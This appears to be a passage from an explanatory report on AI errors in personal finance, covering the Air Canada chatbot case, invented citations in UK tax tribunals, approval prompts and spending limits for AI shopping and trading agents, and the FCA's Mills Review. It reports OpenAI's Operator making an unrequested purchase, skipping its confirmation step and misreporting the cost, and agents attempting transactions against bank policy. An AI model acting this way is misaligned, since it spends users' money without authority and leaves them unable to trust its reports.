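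These results most plausibly mean that a delay helps only when people have something to compare the answer with. The trials don't prove this, because none varied both the length of the delay and access to an independent source. In the meal experiment, people could use the 30-second wait to study the photo and form their own view. A saver who doesn't know the annual ISA limit won't learn it by waiting 30 seconds, or even a day, unless they look it up.

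The saver knows when they will need the money, whether their job is secure and how they would feel about losing a fifth of their savings. Writing these facts down before asking the chatbot gives them something to compare its recommendation with, and could help them choose a suitable product even if they can't judge the tax rules. They need an official page or another person to check the tax rules.

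In the earlier example of moving £10,000 to a better-paying account, a day's delay costs about 80p in interest. If the saver spends five minutes of that day comparing the chatbot's claims with the provider's terms, their time costs £1.67 at £20 an hour, which brings the total to about £2.50. With a one-in-ten chance of error and a check that catches half of all errors, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about £50. If the saver looks nothing up and doesn't reconsider the choice, they lose the 80p without catching any errors.

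## The Air Canada refund case and who pays for an unchecked error

A customer who acts on a wrong answer without checking it doesn't always bear the loss. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that anyone who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests for the discount after the journey.

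Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying for it afterwards. Moffatt therefore spoke to a person before paying but didn't learn that the chatbot was wrong.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Air Canada still refused the refund.

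### The airline's defence and the award

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but didn't provide a copy, so that defence failed too.

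Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. By his own method, the damages should have been C$670.88, but he made two C$10 errors. Moffatt had correctly calculated the gap between the fares paid and two C$380 fares as C$880.36. When Rivers checked this figure, he wrongly changed it to C$870.36 because he used C$1,630.36 as the cost of the tickets instead of C$1,640.36. He made the second error when adding up the discounted outbound fare.

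### Whether Moffatt should have double-checked

The tribunal held that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should compare one part of its website with another, or why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. A customer who found the contradiction would still have had to work out which statement was true.

Checking the chatbot's answer would still have been sensible, even though Moffatt was legally entitled to rely on it. Reading the linked page might have taken two minutes, worth about C$1.20 to someone who values their time at C$35 an hour. With C$650 at stake, checking was worthwhile if the chance of a mistake was above roughly one in 500. Moffatt won the money back, but only 15 months after buying the tickets, and probably would have lost without a screenshot of the answer.

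Courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision, and it doesn't settle whether a clear warning beside the chatbot would have protected the airline. Blanchard and colleagues cite it as a sign that disclosing the risk of error gives a company limited protection, but Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere, which is different from warning that the chatbot could be wrong. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

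### Why the firm should usually do the checking

The tribunal didn't make an economic argument, but a good one supports its result. Whoever can prevent a mistake most cheaply should have the duty to prevent it. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider, a term associated with Guido Calabresi's work on accident law.

Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. If each spends two minutes checking the answer, and their time is worth £20 an hour, the checking costs about £6,700 a year. An employee who knows the policy might correct the chatbot in half a day, for perhaps £150. The correction would also protect customers who don't check, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment most people never opened the links they were given.

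Liability gives the firm a reason to correct the error. Without it, Air Canada would have kept the higher fares Moffatt paid because of its mistake. The incentive may still be too weak, because few people will spend more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars. If one harmed customer in ten makes a successful claim, the firm pays for only about a tenth of the damage.

Compensation could also make customers careless, but the requirement of reasonable reliance limits this. Someone who had read the linked page, noticed the contradiction and booked anyway would have had a much weaker claim than Moffatt. A more serious objection is that firms may respond to liability by making their chatbots vague or removing them, and customers would then lose any useful answers they couldn't get elsewhere. That is still a poor reason to excuse a firm that misstates its own refund policy, which it can easily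 look up.

### When the firm doesn't know the customer's circumstances

The argument is weaker when the mistake depends on facts that only the customer knows. Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly says that a one-year fixed account pays 4.5% and doesn't allow withdrawals. A customer who needs the money in three months for a house deposit opens the account anyway. The bank could have checked every word without finding an error, but the customer could easily have prevented the mistake by thinking about when they would need the money.

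The bank could still have asked, "Will you need this money within a year?" It has to write the question only once, and each customer can answer in a few seconds. The most efficient arrangement is therefore often for the firm to check its own facts and ask about the circumstances that matter, and for the customer to answer accurately. Asking is especially important when customers don't know which facts are relevant, as when chatbots gave Which? foreign rules on medical history because the question hadn't mentioned the UK.

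The argument is harder to apply when the customer brings their own AI to a firm's platform. Friesen (2026) reports in *Who answers for an AI trade that goes wrong* that FAIR Canada, an investor advocacy group, says the brokerage should answer for what the AI does there. A brokerage can block an unusually large order more cheaply than most customers can. But it didn't choose the AI and may know nothing about the conversation that led to the trade, so it would struggle to judge whether a normal-sized order suits the customer.

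### Recourse against advisers and chatbots

In the UK, a person who gets bad advice from a regulated financial adviser can seek compensation through a formal process. They first complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If they are unhappy with the reply, they can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually within six months. The ombudsman considers whether the advice was suitable, so a fall in an investment's value isn't enough by itself to justify compensation. A final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and the maximum award is over £400,000.

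If the firm has gone out of business and can't pay, the customer can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. For bad investment advice, it covers losses of up to £85,000 per person per firm.

Neither body handles a complaint that ChatGPT recommended the wrong pension option, and only 40% of people in the FCA survey knew they would have no formal route. If a chatbot suggests an unsuitable fund and the user buys it through an investment platform that gives no advice, the platform generally isn't responsible for the choice, even if the fund is a regulated product. The compensation scheme may help if the platform collapses, but it doesn't compensate users for choosing an unsuitable fund.

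AI companies' terms of use also put most of the risk on the user. In terms that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users to check answers for accuracy and not to treat them as a substitute for professional advice. Its US terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. UK consumer law makes unfair terms unenforceable, so a British court might not uphold such a cap. But the user would still have to sue, prove the company was at fault and explain why it was reasonable to rely on an answer the company had told them to check.

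This arrangement doesn't always fit the cheapest-preventer argument. When a chatbot gives an out-of-date capital gains tax rate, its developer can correct the error once for millions of users, much as Air Canada could have corrected what its chatbot said about refunds. But an airline has a limited set of policies to check, while a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about every country's taxes and every kind of product. Making its developer pay for every mistake might end free answers about money. The case for liability is stronger when the developer knows about a recurring error and doesn't fix it.

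The chance of recovering a loss can change whether a check is worth making. The pension mistake in Saturn's test could have led to a £17,500 tax bill. If a regulated adviser's client had an 80% chance of recovering all of it, the client's expected loss from that wrong answer would be £3,500, compared with the full £17,500 for a chatbot user who received the same answer. If 1% of answers are wrong and a £20 check catches half of the errors, the check is worth buying only when the expected loss from a wrong answer is more than £4,000. It is therefore worthwhile for the chatbot user but not quite for the client.

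A right to complain about an adviser doesn't necessarily protect the client from HMRC. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* describes a 2026 case in which two pension scheme administrators followed an adviser's consistent but wrong advice about how to respond to official notices. The Upper Tribunal, which hears tax appeals on points of law, agreed that they had no reasonable excuse, though it set aside the lower tribunal's approach to the size of the penalties. In another 2026 case, *Outram v HMRC*, the adviser had told clients to get independent legal advice. According to Kennedys' *HMRC out of time to assess*, the tribunal thought this made their reliance on the adviser less reasonable, but the adviser's advice still helped show that they had not deliberately misled HMRC. Although neither case involved AI, they suggest that relying on ChatGPT would be a weak defence to a penalty for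 carelessness, since chatbots come with similar warnings, but might help rebut an accusation of dishonesty.

### The invented cases in Harber v HMRC

Felicity Harber sold a property and failed to tell HMRC that she owed capital gains tax. HMRC charged her a penalty of £3,265.11, and she appealed without a lawyer. She argued that her mental health, or her ignorance of the law, gave her a reasonable excuse. According to *Using AI for HMRC disputes* (McLaughlin, 2025), she cited nine cases in which a taxpayer had supposedly won with a similar excuse.

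None of the nine cases existed. Harber said a friend in a solicitor's office had given them to her. In December 2023, the First-tier Tribunal, where most tax appeals begin, found that an AI system had generated them. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were invented and didn't know how to check them. She lost because it found she had no reasonable excuse on the facts, and it said the invented cases made no difference to the result.

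The mistake still harmed other people. HMRC's representative and the tribunal both searched for the cases. The tribunal objected to the waste of time and public money and to the delay to other people's appeals. If two people each spent 20 minutes on each case, at £50 an hour, the searches would have cost £300, almost a tenth of the penalty in dispute. The break-even rule counts only the user's own loss, so it understates the value of checking when an error also harms others.

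Harber could have prevented the error with less effort than HMRC, even though she lacked the skill to verify a legal citation and HMRC's staff could do it fairly easily. A person who can't find a case can leave it out, which takes no effort and spares everyone else the search. An appeal based on a reasonable excuse depends mainly on what happened to the taxpayer, who can describe that without citing any cases.

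### Later rulings on people who relied on AI

Later rulings have mostly left Moffatt and Harber intact. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still uses Moffatt as its leading example of a company's liability for its chatbot. Like Harber, the more recent tax cases are about false legal material in an appeal rather than bad financial advice.

Tribunals have generally been lenient with people who made an honest mistake. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), the tribunal called a taxpayer's use of AI "logical and reasonable", according to McLaughlin, even though some of the cases he cited were real but didn't support his argument. This error is harder for a non-expert to detect than an invented case, because a search for the case name will find a real case. ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal* quotes the tribunal's warning that inaccurate AI material "raises the expectations of litigants" as well as wasting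 time. A taxpayer who believes similar people have won may pursue a hopeless appeal.

More money was at stake in *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, which the Upper Tribunal decided in 2025. HMRC wanted to recover £12,918 in coronavirus support payments from Marc Gunnarsson, who had won at the lower tribunal. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*, he filed his written argument the day before the hearing, and HMRC discovered that three of the cases cited in it were fictitious. One of them supported the point HMRC was disputing. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* quotes that case's supposed finding that a claimant's reasonable belief in their eligibility could count in their favour.

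Gunnarsson lost. The tribunal did not consider him "highly culpable", because he had no legal training, but it warned that it might impose sanctions in future cases (ICAEW, *Use of AI criticised in tax case*). Ross Martin's *Misuse of AI in SEISS Upper Tribunal appeal* quotes judicial guidance that litigants rarely have the skills to check a chatbot's legal information but are responsible for what they submit.

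Omar Rafique, a former restaurateur, also failed in 2026 when a tribunal refused to revive his appeal over VAT penalties, although he avoided a contempt charge. He had ignored the tribunal's directions and repeatedly sent it AI-generated documents with fabricated cases, according to Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again*. The judge was sympathetic to the idea that AI might create "a more level playing field" for people without lawyers, City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports.

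A Quebec man cited four decisions invented by ChatGPT in a court filing, even though a lawyer had already told him that they didn't exist. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) describes the case, a dispute with his ex-wife over the division of their assets in which he represented himself. The Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay her C$1,000. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, successful verification hadn't changed his reliance.

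More orders like this may follow. Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, argues that AI has changed the economics of litigation, and *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a call for judges to respond with costs orders. In Canada, decisions on AI-invented cases rose from seven in 2024 to 87 in 2025, with another 74 in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026). About 81% involved people representing themselves.

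Lee (2026) puts 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* in the same category, though he includes suspected and disputed cases, as well as lawyers representing themselves. Neither count shows how often people who use AI in court get something wrong, because nobody knows how many used it without a problem.

Paying a professional doesn't guarantee a check either. In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), the unverified AI material came from the taxpayer's own accountants, a regulated firm. The tribunal found serious procedural failings but refused HMRC's request to strike out the appeal, according to Ross Martin's *Accountants misuse of AI in FTT case*. Gary Elden could still argue his case, but HMRC and the tribunal had to deal with errors that his accountants should have caught. A client can reduce this risk by asking the accountant for a link to each cited case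 or rule and confirming that it exists, although judging whether it supports the argument takes more expertise.

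## Approval prompts, spending limits and delays when AI buys or trades

An agent can spend money by mistake before the user notices. In February 2025, the reporter Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (*I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). He wanted a price comparison and didn't ask Operator to buy anything.

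Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler had logged Operator in to his grocery delivery accounts, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. While he was away from his computer, it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip and charges for delivery, service, priority and a bag brought the total to $31.43. He learned of the purchase from an alert from his credit card app. Operator then reported the total as $19.68.

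According to OpenAI, Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. In this case it didn't, and OpenAI admitted the mistake, said it was examining why Operator "occasionally" didn't send confirmations, and promised stricter requirements. Because Operator itself had to recognise when to ask, it could make a mistake and also skip the confirmation meant to catch it.

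An approval prompt might still have shown Fowler the wrong price, $19.68, if it had repeated Operator's own total. On another task, Operator told him that he could switch from his $68 internet plan to one costing $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the new plan was actually $13 a month cheaper than his old one. Fowler caught the error by looking at the provider's page. An approval prompt is therefore more useful if it takes the price from the seller's checkout rather than the agent's summary.

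### How current agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI also trained its next product, ChatGPT agent, to ask permission before purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a company spokesperson told Sherwood News. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026 and asks before making bookings or payments, according to the software company Spur.

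In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began letting US customers connect an AI agent to a virtual credit card (Robinhood (2026)). Customers can choose to approve every purchase in Robinhood's banking app, which is separate from the agent. If they turn approvals off, they have to set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. The app's approval step or the limit should therefore still apply if the agent fails to ask before buying.

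Under a proposal in Fortune (2026), the retailer would enforce the user's instructions. The agent would carry a digitally signed record of what the user had authorised, and the checkout would compare each purchase with it. Instacart's checkout would then have blocked Operator from buying eggs because Fowler had only asked it to find them, even though Operator had access to Fowler's card.

AI agents still do very little of people's shopping. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier.

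### Trading through Robinhood and Public

Robinhood also lets AI agents trade. Customers open a separate account for the agent and decide how much money to put in it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see the customer's other Robinhood accounts, including balances and order history, but can trade only in its own. A customer with $50,000 at Robinhood who gives the agent $2,000 to buy shares can therefore lose at most $2,000 through its trades.

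Robinhood seems to have become more cautious about letting agents trade without approval. At launch, it promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Its *Trading with your agent* warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to. The more recent *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals as on by default but doesn't specify whether this covers agents from other companies.

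Mills says that Robinhood and the US investment platform Public let customers connect their own agents. In Public's own documents, however, customers build agents inside Public by describing what they want in ordinary language. Public's AI asks follow-up questions and turns the description into a plan, which the customer reviews and activates.

| | Robinhood card | Robinhood trading | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
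| Approval | Each purchase, if the customer chooses | Each trade by default, with the uncertainty above about outside agents | Once, when the customer activates the plan |
| Limit | Monthly, compulsory without approvals | The money in the agent's account | Whatever the customer writes into the plan |
| Afterwards | Spending history in the app | Notification of each trade | Notification of each transaction |

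Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* warns that the firm won't alert customers before a transaction or wait for them to confirm it, and that nobody can cancel or reverse a transaction once it has gone through. This is less of a concern because an approved plan runs the same way every time (Public's *Agents*), so customers can check the plan before approving it, without any pressure to act. If their time is worth £20 an hour, fifteen minutes of careful reading costs £5, or 10p a trade for a plan that makes 50 trades.

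However, the customer has to understand the plan. Public (2026) gives the example of investing another $5,000 in the chip company Nvidia whenever its shares drop 3% or more during a trading day. The example sets no limit on the total, so ten such days would put $50,000 into one company, if the account held that much. Another example reinvests dividends in a fund but allows no more than $2,000 a quarter, which is much safer.

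A third example is the instruction to "generate $2,000 in protective put premiums". A put is an option to sell an investment at a set price. Investors pay a premium to buy puts for protection. To earn premiums, they have to sell puts, which exposes them to risk. A non-expert could easily approve a plan that does the opposite of what they intended.

Both firms make customers responsible for the losses. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes a Robinhood spokesperson as saying that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. Public limits most of its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, and expects the customer to act immediately to limit any loss. Two members of Congress cited disclaimers like these in a June 2026 request for information about agentic trading (Foster and Sherman, 2026). *Major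 Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that US banks have also warned customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes.

These mistakes may be common. Adoni describes contests in which leading AI models traded with real money. Most lost money and traded too much, and the models made very different decisions when given the same instructions. But relatively few people are exposed so far. According to The Information, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026. The comparison site Finder puts the number at about 200,000, apparently from later in the year.

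### Why people stop reading approval prompts

An approval prompt can catch a mistake only if the user reads it. People check a reliable system less, and frequent prompts can get them into the habit of approving without reading.

The best figures on approval rates come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. Careful users would also approve 93% of proposals if 93% were good, so this doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But Anthropic had also found that experienced users more often let Claude Code act without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%.

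Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in. This can work well in programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It is riskier with money, because the payment may already have gone through by the time the user interrupts.

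Research on web browsers suggests that people pay attention to some warnings. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings. One plausible reason is that certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people had learned to expect false alarms. The design of the warnings also mattered, since people clicked through only a third of similar certificate warnings in Firefox.

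Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases, two of which are wrong and would lose £50 each. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each prompt and catches half of the errors saves £50 and spends 50 minutes, worth about £17. Someone who taps "approve" within two seconds and catches one error in 20 saves only £5 on average. The second person spends just over three minutes in total, so the prompts are still worth having, but £95 of the £100 expected loss remains. A customer who approved a bad purchase may also find it harder to dispute the payment later.

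Companies may have a reason to make approval quick. According to Landymore, Meta's Muse agents are free to use, and Meta hopes to cover their cost with fees from the purchases the agents make. A prompt that makes someone reconsider a purchase could therefore cost Meta money. But unwanted purchases would probably drive users away.

### What limits and later reviews can catch

Several other controls need less attention from the user than approving every action. Each stops some errors and misses others.

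| Control | Errors it can stop | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Very large purchases and long runs of small ones | Any bad purchase within the cap |
| List of permitted payees | Payments to fake shops or unknown accounts | The wrong item or amount from a permitted payee |
| Approval above a threshold | Expensive mistakes, if the user reads the prompt | Small mistakes, and large ones split into several payments |
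| Review afterwards | Repeated mistakes, and those the user can undo | Losses that have already become permanent |
| Cancellation period | Mistakes the user notices in time | Mistakes the user doesn't look for or understand |

Most of these controls would not have stopped Operator from buying the eggs. A $200 monthly cap, a list of approved payees that included Instacart, or a rule requiring approval above $50 would each have allowed the purchase. A $20 cap on each purchase would have blocked it. Fowler learned of the purchase within minutes through an alert from his credit card app, but only after it had gone through.

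A spending cap works best when the user knows what the task should cost. Robinhood's examples include buying a durable dog toy for no more than $30 and cake ingredients for no more than $50. The agent can still buy a bad toy, but the user can lose at most $30. A monthly limit gives weaker protection because the user has to set it high enough for a whole month's shopping, and one mistake could use all of it.

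A list of permitted payees is most useful against fraud. If an agent may pay only the landlord, the electricity company and one supermarket, a fake shop can't trick it into paying. The list won't stop the agent from sending the landlord £1,500 instead of £150. Some brokers offer a similar control for trades. One in Finder's comparison lets customers restrict an agent to approved investments and limit the size and value of its orders. It also requires manual confirmation of every order.

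The break-even rule can help set the threshold for approval. Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases are mistakes, and a careful 30-second check catches half of them. At £20 an hour, each check costs about 17p, so the break-even loss is about £17. A prompt is worthwhile only for purchases where a mistake could lose more than that. The threshold should rise if the agent proves more reliable.

For example, an agent might make 36 purchases of £10 and four of £200 in a month. Requiring approval only for purchases above £17 would produce four prompts instead of 40 and still cover £800 of the £1,160 spent. With fewer prompts, the user is more likely to read each one. But the agent could also make ten £16 payments without asking, so it makes sense to also cap the total it can spend without approval.

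All of these controls can miss an unsuitable financial product. An agent could put someone's emergency savings into a well-known share fund from a permitted provider, within the spending limit, and the approval prompt would show only the correct name and amount.

Having to approve every action also defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. Mills argues that agents could help people who are short of time or confidence by continuously comparing products and switching to better ones. If these people have to study every proposed switch, they may do nothing, as before. A threshold for requiring approval is a reasonable compromise. The agent could move small amounts between the user's own savings accounts without asking, but would need approval to lock money away or send it to someone else.

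### Whether the user can undo the action

A purchase that the user can return for a full refund usually doesn't need checking in advance. If an agent orders a £200 coat in the wrong size and returning it costs £4, the loss is £4 plus some inconvenience. By the calculation above, a 30-second check isn't worthwhile for a possible loss below £17. The user can just check the coat when it arrives, as long as the return period hasn't ended.

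In the UK, shoppers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Exceptions include perishable food, such as Fowler's eggs, and hotel bookings for specific dates. If an agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend, the user may lose the whole price, so an approval prompt is more useful for a £100 room than for a £200 coat that can be returned.

A trade is harder to undo. If an agent buys £2,000 of the wrong shares and they fall 5% before the user notices, selling them recovers £1,900, minus any trading costs. The user may also have to pay tax if the agent sold another investment at a profit to fund the purchase. But the loss is usually far less than £2,000 if the user notices quickly, so an immediate alert and a pause button are worth having. Public sends immediate alerts and lets customers pause an agent instantly (Public's *Agents*).

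A customer who sends a bank transfer to the wrong person can lose the full amount. Their bank may ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the request may fail. Card payments are safer because the customer can often dispute them. The difference will matter more if agents begin to pay directly from bank accounts, as one did in the UK trial in TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. US banks have already detected customers' personal agents inside their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents tried to make transactions in breach of bank policy. The Fortune proposal sensibly suggests that a bank transfer could trigger a new confirmation request, even when the user has already authorised the task.

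A cancellation period lets the user stop a payment before it becomes irreversible. For example, an agent could schedule a transfer for the next evening and tell the user straight away. The user then has time to look up the payee or ask someone, which they wouldn't have when answering an approval prompt in a supermarket queue. But unlike with an approval prompt, the payment goes ahead if the user ignores the message. For large transfers, it would be better to combine the delay with a requirement that the user approve the payment.

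Waiting doesn't suit every purchase. Robinhood gives the example of an agent that buys newly released trainers as soon as the price drops below $300. The trainers could sell out within minutes, and trading agents may act even faster. Adoni reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is unrealistic for a person to review each action at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank is looking at alternatives such as kill switches, which shut a system down, and circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

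This objection applies much less to ordinary saving and investing, where a day's delay usually costs very little on average. Share prices might rise or fall sharply that day, but a non-expert has no good way to predict which. If a strategy works only when nobody has time to check the trades, a non-expert should probably not use it with money they can't afford to lose.

### The UK power to delay suspicious payments

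UK banks and other payment firms normally have to get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have given them until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order when they are investigating a suspicious payment. If a customer orders a suspicious payment on a Monday, the bank can hold it until the end of Friday.

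To delay a payment, the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and can use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, before deciding whether to pay. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs from them. It must also cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

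This delay applies only when the bank suspects something is wrong, unlike a timer on every payment, and the bank can use the time to look for new evidence. Suppose a bank holds 100 payments of £2,000, of which 20 are frauds. Each investigation costs £15, and each delay costs a genuine customer £10. If the bank stops half of the frauds, it prevents £20,000 of losses at a total cost of £2,300. If it instead held 100 payments at random, with one payment in 10,000 fraudulent, and still stopped half of the frauds, the investigations and delays would cost about £2,500 and prevent an average loss of £10.

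These figures are illustrative, and there is little public evidence about how the power works in practice. We can't tell from total fraud losses how much money it has saved or how many genuine payments banks have held up. Rules requiring banks to reimburse most victims of payment scams also began in October 2024. Those rules gave banks another strong reason to stop suspicious payments, so any change in fraud losses since then would be hard to attribute to the delays.

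A genuine payment can also be urgent. If a bank delays a house deposit for four days, the maximum allowed, the buyer could lose the house, and the bank's duty to cover interest and charges wouldn't necessarily compensate for that. Banks can reduce this harm by contacting the customer quickly and releasing the payment as soon as they are satisfied it is genuine, which may take only a short phone call.

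The power could help when a fraudster tricks an AI agent into paying a fake shop. The bank would need to contact the customer directly, because an agent that has been tricked might confirm the payment. But the power doesn't cover mistakes that involve no fraud, such as the agent paying the landlord ten times too much. To catch those, the user would have to set up a delay or an approval threshold in advance, ideally with the bank, so the agent can't turn it off.

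## Rules that require human review

Users choose whether to set spending limits and approval thresholds, but some laws and contracts require a person to oversee what an AI produces, mostly when a firm uses it. The Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, is the main UK discussion of how far this oversight should go. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, drew on 140 written submissions and describes five roles a person can have when AI handles a financial task.

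| Role of the person | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | AI explains the features of an account |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | A customer and a chatbot build a budget step by step |
| Consultant | The AI takes the lead and asks the person for guidance | AI plans a switch to new products and asks about preferences |
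| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the person authorises it | AI prepares a transfer for the customer to approve |
| Observer | The AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors it | AI pays bills and moves money between accounts |

An operator can check an answer before acting on it, but an observer sees what happened only afterwards, so any check before money moves has to be built into the limits they set at the start. Mills doesn't expect every service to reach the observer stage and thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous.

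Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to control an action more tightly if it involves a lot of money or matters greatly to the customer. For example, a person would probably still review complex complaints, disputed transactions and possible fraud. This forecast fits the break-even rule. But a routine task can be hard to reverse. Cancelling a £15-a-month life insurance policy is a small transaction, yet a customer who has fallen ill since buying it may be unable to get the same cover again.

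### Reviewers who can't review

Mills warns that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard". It can fail because reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or accept the AI's output too readily. An employee who has to approve 200 AI-drafted complaint decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the screen shows the AI's summary but not the customer's letter, even an unhurried reviewer can't tell what the summary left out.

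According to Mills, a firm that says someone is "in the loop" must also decide what that person should do, what they see, when they can intervene and how they record a disagreement. These are sensible requirements, but a firm could meet all of them without knowing what share of wrong decisions its reviewers catch. It could measure this by adding some decisions it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

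### What Mills recommends and how the FCA has responded

The Review asks the FCA to:

- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that don't
- strengthen oversight across the whole financial system
- monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt its rules
- expand its AI Lab, where firms test new products
- lay the foundations for AI agents in finance
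- use AI in its own supervision
- develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage money.

None of these is a general duty to have a person review AI output. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the Review recommends neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. Mills relies mainly on two existing sets of rules, the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for their customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. Mills thinks that both still apply but that firms and regulators need to work out how senior managers can answer for increasingly autonomous systems.

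Mills leaves the FCA's board and executives to decide what to do with the recommendations. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, welcomed them in July and said relying on those two sets of rules had been critical to keeping pace with AI (FCA). According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027.

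By October, the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, which added no new requirements. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples reveal little about what the FCA expects.

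The FCA was more specific about agents on 24 November. A company may need authorisation if its agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, even if the company calls itself a technology provider (Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Banks and other regulated firms remain fully responsible when they use another company's AI, and their senior managers are accountable for the models in their area. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits (O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). The UK approach therefore makes someone responsible for the system but doesn't require anyone to read each answer.

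For general-purpose chatbots, the FCA has asked only for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", with no deadline. The trials described earlier give little reason to expect much from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A disclaimer could be more useful if it corrected a specific false belief. In an FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes. Telling them that it isn't, and that they would have no formal way to complain, would give them a reason to check.

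### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

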